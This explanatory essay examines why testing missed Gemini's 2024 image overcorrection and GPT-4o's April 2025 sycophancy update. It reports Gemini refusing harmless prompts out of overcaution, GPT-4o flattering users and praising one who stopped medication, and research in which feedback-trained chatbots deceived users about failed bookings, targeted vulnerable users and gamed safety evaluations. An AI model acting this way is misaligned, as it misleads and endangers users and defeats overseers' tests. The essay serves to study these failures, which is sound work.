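# Why pre-release testing missed the overcorrections in Gemini and GPT-4o

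## What happened to Gemini and GPT-4o?

In February 2024 Google stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from making pictures of people. The company had tuned the image generator to show people of many ethnicities, and users found that it did so even when this was historically inaccurate, as in pictures of German soldiers in 1943. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, less than a week after releasing it. The updated model flattered users and praised bad ideas, some of them dangerous.

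Google and OpenAI each changed a model's behaviour on purpose, Google in Gemini's image generation and OpenAI in GPT-4o's text responses. Both changes went further than the companies wanted, and both companies learned this from the public, when testing before release should have revealed it first. Fortune's *Sergey Brin Google definitely messed up Gemini image generation* (2024) reports that Brin, Google's cofounder, later blamed the Gemini failure mostly on "not thorough testing". OpenAI had run several kinds of check on its update and released it anyway.

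### Post-training, reward signals and overshoot

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model on a very large body of raw text until it can continue almost any passage. This "base model" contains a great deal of information but has no consistent manner. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to turn it into an assistant with a particular manner and values.

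OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in ChatGPT's post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly and less likely to give the kinds that score poorly. OpenAI uses many of these scores, called reward signals, at once. Different signals assess whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the mix of signals and weights shapes the model's final behaviour.

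A developer shapes a chatbot's manner indirectly, by choosing what to reward, and then has to look at what the model has learned. Sometimes the result is overshoot, meaning that a deliberate change goes further than the developer intended or spreads to cases it was not meant for.

A harmless example came to light in 2026 with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. A reward signal meant to favour good answers in that style also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that "Nerdy" accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. The rest appeared in other modes, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the signal, but its next model, GPT-5.5, which never had a "Nerdy" personality, had started training before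 anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts that employees noticed the same habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

Goblins in a model's output are easy to spot and do little damage. The overcorrections in Gemini and GPT-4o were harder to define because a range of faces and a friendly tone are usually desirable.

### Gemini's pictures of people

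Google added image generation to the Gemini app in early February 2024, the same month it renamed the app from Bard. It built the feature on Imagen 2, its own image model.

Google had reasons to tune Gemini's image generator. Image generators learn from captioned pictures and tend to reproduce the stereotypes in them. Robertson, in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, recalled a Washington Post investigation from the year before in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white figures, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of colour every time. Google had also been embarrassed in 2015, when its Photos app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas.

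Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the tuning in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the company wanted the feature to work for users all over the world and to avoid known traps such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He said that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people, but that a prompt for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what it describes.

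*Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*, the Bangkok Post's reprint of a New York Times report, describes a user who asked Gemini for an image of a German soldier in 1943. Gemini refused, but when the user misspelled the request as "1943 German Solidier", it produced several images of people of colour in German uniform. Gemini also drew Chinese couples and Black couples on request but refused to draw white ones. Its stated reason was to avoid "harmful stereotypes and biases".

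Some of the evidence about Gemini is stronger than the rest. A picture of a Black woman as an American founding father circulated widely, but *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* notes that the Associated Press could not verify the prompts behind that picture or those of the soldiers. When Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers" on 21 February, Gemini returned almost exclusively white men. Robertson's request for "a US senator from the 1800s" is more reliable evidence because Robertson typed the prompt and kept the result. Gemini introduced the pictures as diverse, and they included what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although the first woman senator, who was white, did not serve until 1922. A colleague of Robertson's also got the soldiers to appear in the mobile app.

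Other complaints were weaker. A former Google employee had objected that prompts such as "a picture of an American woman" produced overwhelmingly people of colour. No single picture is right or wrong for such a prompt. The question, as Robertson put it, is how to represent a diverse real group in a handful of invented portraits. The same tendency could therefore be an error, a matter of taste or what Google wanted, depending on the prompt.

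Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures but had made no exception for prompts where variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. The soldier request produced both behaviours within two attempts. Raghavan did not say whether Google did the tuning by training the image model, by having the chatbot add instructions to users' prompts, or both, so his account of the technical cause is much vaguer than the one OpenAI later gave for GPT-4o.

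The pictures spread on X, largely through right-wing accounts and with help from the platform's owner, Elon Musk. On Wednesday 21 February, Google conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark" in some historical images, but said that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing. On Thursday it paused the generation of all images of people. Raghavan published his explanation on Friday 23 February and promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back. It returned in August 2024 on a new model, Imagen 3, at first only as an early-access version in English for paying customers. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions improved evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output.

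### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024, when the model arrived in ChatGPT, and the following spring. The one at issue began to reach users on 24 April 2025, and the rollout finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

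*Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". ChatGPT answered, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big". *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (VentureBeat, 2025) reports that when another user pitched a joke business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it.

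The most alarming reply went to a critic who was testing ChatGPT. In a message reproduced in VentureBeat's *Ex OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), the critic posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised this person's strength and courage and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Invented prompts and chosen screenshots cannot show how common such replies were, but milder flattery was easy to find in ordinary use. When Goldman asked for comments on an outline, ChatGPT's reply included "amazing" and "a game-changer" (*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, 2025).

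This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Most of the replies that caused the outcry were social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Testers can use an answer key to catch a model agreeing with a false factual claim, such as a wrong date or sum, but they have no answer key for social sycophancy because whether a cafe or a gag gift deserves encouragement is a matter of judgement.

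OpenAI had already rejected sycophancy in its Model Spec, which said the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". If a user asked for criticism of an idea, the assistant was supposed to give constructive feedback as "a firm sounding board". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Raghavan's example of the veterinarian shows the same problem in Gemini. Both models had missed their makers' stated aims, so neither dispute was really about what those aims should be.

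OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. Changes to a system prompt take effect at once and need no retraining. Simon Willison, a software developer, compared the two versions (Willison, 2025). The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

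The old wording did not cause the fault, though the comparison made it seem to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, encouraged that reading by writing on X that the original system message had had "unintended behavior effects". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The patch was a stopgap until OpenAI could replace the model.

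OpenAI began that replacement on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable, and ChatGPT went back to the version from late March. Employees knew the withdrawn update as HH and the March version as GG. Altman's complaint on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic applied to both. On Tuesday 29 April OpenAI announced the reversal and published a short explanation. On Friday 2 May it published a much longer one, which is the source of most of what outsiders know about how the update was trained and tested.

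### OpenAI's account of the cause

OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". A thumbs-up is short-term feedback because it records a user's reaction to one answer, not whether the user is glad of the advice a month later.

On 2 May OpenAI explained in more detail that the update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

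Several changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user asks whether to open a cafe that serves soggy cereal, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs data score them 0.4 and 0.9. When the primary signal has all the weight, training favours the frank answer. If one change to the training recipe moves a fifth of the weight to the thumbs data, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. If a different change moves another fifth, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. An engineer who tested each change alone would have seen the frank answer score higher both times.

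The real update was more complicated than this. Fresher data is not a reward signal, and OpenAI did not explain how it might have contributed. The company said it had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish the weights or say what the primary signal was, and it called its account an "early assessment". It also did not report training the same model again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, which would settle the matter.

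Other sources give OpenAI's account some support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They reported that the teams that analysed the update came to much the same conclusion, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies found some sycophantic behaviours grow stronger after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that trains models on people's preferences. Those studies suggested that a preference for agreeable answers might be the reason. But the paper says the existing explanation of how biased comparisons make a model more sycophantic is incomplete. OpenAI's account is therefore plausible and probably right in outline, but it remains the company's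 own diagnosis. In July 2025 Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) observed that OpenAI had given only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

### OpenAI's checks before release

Google has described its testing of Gemini's pictures only briefly, while OpenAI explained its whole procedure in its post of 2 May. OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a new version of GPT-4o before releasing it to the public. A check is launch-blocking if failing it stops the release.

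| Check | What it looks at | Could it block the launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scored answers to fixed sets of prompts: mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Not formally; OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour; no test for sycophancy |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk with it at length | Not formally | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
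| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harms by malicious users; also answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | No failure reported |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users who get the new version | Not formally, though the results weighed heavily | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI described only its safety checks as able to block a launch, and those mostly covered users who want to do harm. The person in the medication example is mainly a danger to themselves and asks for nothing forbidden. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, which is closer to this case, but a model can handle a direct question about suicide well and still congratulate someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception too, but had used them more to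 track progress than to block a launch.

None of this testing covered sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Some expert testers were uneasy, but the scores were good and users were satisfied, so OpenAI chose to launch.

The kind of release each company thought it was making also mattered. Gemini's pictures of people were a new feature. Google had no earlier public version, so testers had no baseline to compare the feature with, and the company had nothing to put back when it failed. Google switched the pictures off and took about six months to restore them. OpenAI was replacing a model in a service that 500 million people used every week. It could compare the new model with the previous version before the launch and go back to that version afterwards, which is why the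 repair took about a day.

An update attracts less scrutiny than a new product. OpenAI publishes a system card, a public report on how it tested the model, for big launches. It expected the April update to GPT-4o to be "fairly subtle" and said it did not proactively announce it, although Altman posted about it on X. The update's three-sentence entry in the release notes did not mention the new reward signal.

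## Why did GPT-4o's offline evaluations look good?

OpenAI's offline evaluations gave the April update good scores mainly because none of them measured sycophancy. An offline evaluation can reveal a fault only if its prompts can elicit the fault and its scoring penalizes it. Even then, averaging the failures with hundreds of unrelated successes can hide them. OpenAI has published too little about its scoring to rule out these further problems.

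### A rule without a test

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said its offline evaluations had not been "broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior". Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its research on related problems included mirroring, a model's tendency to reflect a user's views and mood. But OpenAI had no required test of whether each new version followed the Model Spec's rule against flattery.

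OpenAI had extensive evaluations for other rules in the Model Spec, such as those on privacy, disallowed content and the instruction hierarchy, which settles whose instructions a model follows when they conflict. Testers can usually set clear criteria for passing these evaluations. For example, they can check whether the model gives out a stranger's home address when a user asks for it. Deciding where encouragement turns into flattery is much harder. After the rollback, OpenAI's head of model behaviour told Reddit users that the company was still thinking about how to evaluate sycophancy in a more objective and "scalable" way, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025).

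People had also changed how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that many now came to it for "deeply personal advice", a use the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A fixed set of test prompts reflects the uses its writers had in mind, and a model could become much worse at giving personal advice without scoring lower on mathematics or coding.

One would expect OpenAI's personality tests to pick up a change in personality, so it is puzzling that they didn't. OpenAI has not published the tests. They may have had no prompts that invited flattery, or they may have rewarded it. Developers often grade answers with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers according to a written rubric. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to write rubrics for desirable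 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions to the model did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric gave credit to answers that "validate their views" and marked down those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

A judge using either rubric might well have scored the April update as an improvement. The Meta researchers searched for values likely to have this effect, so their examples do not show how OpenAI's tests worked. But they suggest that a good personality score could have been misleading rather than just uninformative.

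### What the safety tests looked for

The launch-blocking safety tests mostly covered malicious users, and their method would not have worked for sycophancy anyway. A typical test of this kind gives the model a forbidden request and checks whether it refuses. But refusing to talk to someone who announces a rash decision and hopes for encouragement would itself be a bad answer. A tester would have to judge whether the model had supported the person without endorsing the decision. OpenAI later found that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, and a check for refusals would miss those faults too.

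Red-teaming might have found such cases, since red-teamers choose their own prompts and can follow up on odd answers. OpenAI reserves red-teaming for frontier models (its most capable ones) and for models that introduce risky new kinds of product. OpenAI expected this update to be subtle, so it hardly fits either category, and the company did not say whether anyone had red-teamed it.

### Testing changes separately

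Before launching the April model, OpenAI evaluated the combined effect of changes that had seemed beneficial separately, but its evaluations did not cover sycophancy.

More separate trials would not have solved this. Suppose a release combines ten changes. Testing each alone takes ten trials, and testing every pair takes another 45. There are 1,013 ways to combine two or more of the ten, and no developer can train and test a model for each. In practice, the developer evaluates only the combination it intends to ship, so whether it catches a problem depends on what that final evaluation covers.

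The effect of a harmful change may also be too small to notice at first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 20 of their value rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. For each value, they trained one copy with a judge that favoured the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. They counted how often each copy agreed with a user when it should have objected. After 10 training steps, the two groups of copies differed by only 0.34 percentage points. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 points after 1,000, when the rates were 39.88 and 36.93 percent.

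To measure differences of this size, the researchers needed more than 3,000 prompts per copy, all written to tempt a model into agreement. An engineer who tried the supportiveness rubric in a short training run and checked the result with a general test set would very probably have seen nothing wrong. However, the researchers had chosen values they expected to cause trouble, and 20 values they picked at random pushed the model in both directions. Most well-meant rewards may therefore be harmless in this respect, but a developer cannot use a general test score to tell which ones are.

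### How a large average hides a few bad answers

Even if OpenAI's test set had included some prompts that could bring out flattery, the overall score might still have looked fine. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 prompts, the old model answers 85 percent well, and only 20 prompts could bring out flattery. The old model fails 2 of those 20 (10 percent), and the new model fails 10 (50 percent). If nothing else changes, the eight additional failures lower the overall score from 85.0 to 84.2 percent.

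Testers judge a fall of 0.8 points against the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary between samples of similar prompts. For a pass rate *p* on *n* prompts, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With a pass rate of 85% on 1,000 prompts, it is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.1 points. The fall is smaller than one standard error, so testers would normally put it down to chance, and few developers would delay a release over it.

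Real updates make the problem worse because they usually improve something. If the new model were one percentage point better on the other 980 prompts, it would gain nearly 10 good answers. The total score would rise even though flattery had become five times as common.

Running both versions on the same prompts helps a little, since testers can count the answers that got better or worse. Eight new failures would stand out if nothing else changed. But a retrained model words almost every answer differently, and many borderline answers will switch between good and bad. If 50 other answers changed in each direction, testers would find 58 that got worse and 50 that got better, a split that could easily occur by chance.

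The fault becomes obvious only when testers look at the 20 prompts separately. The pass rate on them drops by 40 points, which is about three times the standard error of the difference, even with so few prompts.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. According to its figures, which Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of all conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. The overall rate would probably have been even lower if Anthropic had included conversations about code and mathematics, where there is usually less to flatter.

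### What a single prompt leaves out

Many offline tests send the model a single message, with no earlier conversation, and score the reply. A ChatGPT user may have months of earlier chats, facts stored in ChatGPT's memory and a conversation that has gone on for an hour. In its first post about the update, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". The company was explaining its training, but the same oversight is easy to make in testing. OpenAI has not said how much history, if any, its offline prompts included.

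The Meta study measured the effect of one part of this background. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assembled 3,298 test messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user. Each message made one claim, with a label such as false, contested or impossible to verify. The researchers gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, the messages on their own and in 12 other conditions. In some of these, the model first received a one-paragraph profile of the user. In others, it received a long conversation, or both. An LLM judge recorded "inappropriate agreement" whenever a model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction.

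When the profile fitted the user and came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile of the same user, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
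| Profile of the same user, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55, depending on the conversation |
| Long conversation about science, mathematics and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

The models became more agreeable when they had a profile of the person they were talking to. A profile of another user made little difference, so the extra text before the message does not explain the result. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, perhaps because the models gave less weight to earlier text.

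The user's wording also mattered. With no profile or prior conversation, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent of the time when the user seemed open to it. Soon after the rollback, Fortune (2025) reported a related concern that a sycophantic model may answer the same question differently if the phrasing changes slightly. A tester who writes every prompt as a neutral, open-minded question will therefore find a lower rate of inappropriate agreement than one who writes as if they have already decided.

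These figures do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. The users were fictional, and their messages were designed to elicit sycophancy. The researchers also wrote or selected all the context in advance and scored only the final reply. This allows a clean comparison, but it leaves out conversations in which a model's praise leads the user to make a bolder claim, which then brings more praise.

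The result is still relevant to the April update, which changed how ChatGPT used its memory. OpenAI had no evidence that memory had a broad effect, but the Meta study makes such an effect more plausible, at least when the model has access to an accurate profile. ChatGPT's memories of a user, though, may be sparse or wrong. If OpenAI ran its offline prompts without any user memory, those tests left out one of the features it had just changed.

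### Would a sycophancy test have caught the update?

A test for flattery would probably have caught the problem, because the flattery was crude and users ran into it within days. OpenAI also had the March version for comparison, so testers could have checked whether the new model gave more praise than the old one. They would not have needed to decide how much praise is too much in general.

A basic method of testing for sycophancy existed by 2022, when a team at Anthropic led by Ethan Perez published prompts in which a user describes their background and opinions and then asks a question on which people disagree. A sycophantic model gives whichever answer suits the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and that training on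 human feedback may contribute.

A rough test also doesn't take long to write. Thacker (2025) published one in *Introducing the Glazing Score* ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise) on 30 April, six days after the update began to reach users. Its checks include whether a model validates obviously irrational beliefs or goes along with conspiratorial ones. ChatGPT had behaved similarly when it congratulated the supposed user who believed radio signals were coming through the walls.

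Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thought that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he also wondered what those tests would have shown, and he went on to test ChatGPT after the rollback. Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory* lists the resulting article under a subtitle that calls the results "extremely weird" and adds, "We're a Long Way from Making AI Behave." If the results puzzled someone with Adler's experience, who already knew what had gone wrong, a sycophancy score might not have given OpenAI's staff a clear answer in April.

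### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. The year before OpenAI's update, they studied chatbots trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbots learned to manipulate people, and standard tests often failed to detect the manipulation.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users, in most settings another copy of the same Llama model. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. In the first, a user confides a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, as if to a therapist. In the second, a user wants to book a ticket but the booking tool fails. In the third, a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, a user raises a political question.

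After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without users comparing two answers. The new version then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle continued until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. In the booking conversations, it learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned it. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when a user was considering something harmful, and to agree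 strongly with political opinions, however extreme.

In these first experiments, all the simulated users gave ratings that could reward bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an unwelcome truth, so the researchers divided the therapy users into a group that preferred sound advice and a group that rewarded encouragement. The second group's background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were in this group, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the hints. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

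An offline evaluation could easily miss a model like that. If no prompt hints that the user is gullible or dependent, the model may pass every one. Even if the prompts match the real mix of users, only 20 in every 1,000 will come from susceptible people, as in the worked example above, so failures on those prompts will barely change the average score.

The researchers tested their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often showed no substantial increase in either, although the models now encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. Reading the models' reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard, because when the researchers gave the models a hidden scratchpad to think in before answering, they mostly used it to justify whatever the training had rewarded.

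Attempts to repair the models had mixed results. Adding safety-training examples throughout the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety evaluations, sometimes to a level better than before any training on user ratings. This was probably because the safety examples resembled the test prompts more than they resembled a conversation with a dependent user, so the models learned to behave well on the tests. Using LLM judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

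The experiment is limited as evidence about ChatGPT because language models played all the users and the chatbots were far smaller than the leading commercial systems of the time. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. They argue only that a small fraction of real people plausibly give ratings like these. It is not known how often a company's training would lead a chatbot to find and exploit such people.

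The April update was also much easier to detect than the models in the 2 percent experiment. It flattered all sorts of people, including a journalist who wanted comments on an outline, so testers would not have needed to imitate a vulnerable person to see the flattery. The experiment is a better guide to what a sycophancy test might miss after a developer has removed the obvious flattery.

### Agreeing with facts and approving of choices

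OpenAI could also have chosen a test for the wrong kind of sycophancy. The simplest test to build uses questions with known answers. A tester asks each one, asks it again while hinting at a wrong answer, and counts how often the model gives in. GPT-4o could have done well on this and still praised the plan to sell excrement on a stick. In the medication example, the user believed something false, but much of the harm lay in ChatGPT's praise for the user's strength and courage. A model can congratulate the user on leaving their family without confirming their belief about the radio signals.

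Training may even make these two kinds of sycophancy diverge. Rewarding correctness discourages a model from accepting a wrong date or sum, but has little effect on how warmly it praises a business plan. If the April changes gave user ratings more influence while training still rewarded factual accuracy, social sycophancy could have risen sharply with little change in how often the model accepted users' factual errors. OpenAI has not published separate results for the two, so this is conjecture.

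Users probably care about the difference. Fortune (2026) observed that few people want false information from a chatbot, but that they may enjoy one that makes them feel better about a wrong choice. The article also suggests that a gushing tone is an unreliable sign of sycophancy. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers behind a study of sycophantic advice in the journal *Science*, said that the team had varied the tone while keeping the content the same, and that tone did not affect the results. A search for words such as "amazing" might have exposed the April update, but it would miss a model that endorses a bad decision in a calm, reasonable tone.

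Social sycophancy has no answer key, so testing for it requires a substitute. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* describes how researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford used verdicts from a Reddit forum where people recount a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers compared the forum's verdicts on 4,000 posts with those of eight language models, including GPT-4o. In 42 percent of cases, the models sided with people whose behaviour the forum had judged inappropriate. Reddit users are not an authority on ethics, and like the models they hear only one side of the story, but their verdicts give testers a standard that is independent of the user's own opinion.

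Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages about facts, moral questions, users' beliefs about themselves, users' own work and the nature of AI. Their scoring also allows for claims that nobody else can check, such as a personal experience, where a good answer may acknowledge what the person felt without accepting everything they conclude from it. A test with only right and wrong answers can't include such cases, which most resemble the conversations that embarrassed OpenAI.

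A fairly modest test would probably have caught the sycophancy in the April update if it had used open-ended prompts about personal decisions, unfinished work and strange beliefs, and if OpenAI had looked at the results separately from its other scores. Comparing the update with the March version would have understated the problem, since Altman considered that version too sycophantic as well, but the difference was large enough for the public to notice. Anthropic's 2022 method measures whether a model adopts the user's opinions, so it might have missed extravagant praise for a bad plan. The update could easily have received another good score on a test of whether it agreed with false claims.

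## Why did users in the A/B test prefer the flattering model?

The people in OpenAI's trial probably liked the April update because its answers were pleasant, and the trial measured little else. It could not show whether the answers were true or the advice worked. OpenAI had also begun to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings during training, so good ratings in the trial partly showed that the training had worked. But experiments and voting data suggest that people's taste for agreement is weaker and less general than this episode makes it seem, and some of the update's appeal may have been unrelated to flattery.

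### What the trial measured

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users and leaves the rest with the old one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the change. The method works well for an online shop that wants to know which page sells more shoes, because the shop can count sales directly. A chatbot company cannot count good answers, so it has to rely on signs that users found the answers good.

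OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. It has not said how many people took part, how long the trial ran or how large the new version's advantage was. It later said that its A/B tests lacked "the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail.

Thumbs ratings come only from people who bother to click. A thumbs-down is easy to understand, because people click it in frustration, but Lambert (2025) wondered in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* who regularly clicks the thumbs-up. Side-by-side comparisons draw in people who might not otherwise rate anything, but those people usually choose before they have acted on the advice. Usage is even harder to interpret, because the log looks the same whether a person who comes back the next day got a useful answer or an enjoyable compliment. Users also can't be expected to reliably mark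 down false answers, since they mostly ask about things they don't know.

Thumbs ratings also come too early to reflect the results of advice, as ratings of Claude show. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran an automated classifier over more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The classifier flagged conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed Claude a moral judgement or personal decision. These received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

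The share was also above average when the user had visibly come to believe something false. It was well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted. Those users often said in the same conversation that they regretted it. The comparison is uncontrolled, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Still, a short trial will collect many ratings from people who have just received advice and few from people who have experienced its results.

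### Training and testing on the same signal

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge the result.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains the mathematics of training on a reward of this kind. In the standard idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. When β is small, training makes agreement with a user's error more common if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can have the same effect even if correcting answers get a higher reward on average.

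Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 percent of its answers, and users approve of 90 percent of the flattering answers and 60 percent of the frank ones (these numbers are invented). Overall approval is 66 percent. If the reward equals the approval rate and β is 5, training raises the share of flattering answers to 53 percent and overall approval to 76 percent, though neither kind of answer has improved. An A/B test would correctly find that users liked the new version more, and a developer who used approval to measure quality would conclude that the model had improved.

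The trial did have some value, because live users can expose mistakes in a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, and the chatbot can learn to exploit its mistakes and may end up writing answers that score well but annoy real people. Lambert inferred that OpenAI had built a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and thought it had probably proved too easy to over-optimise. But a trial with live users can't expose a gap between what users like and what is good for them, because the training data came from users with the same likes.

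OpenAI did not say that it had trained on side-by-side choices or usage, so these data may have been more independent of its training. But they too came from the people who had asked the questions. Someone asking about their own business plan has much more reason to want it to be brilliant than a stranger reading the same reply. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, who thought that sycophancy "probably results" when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers.

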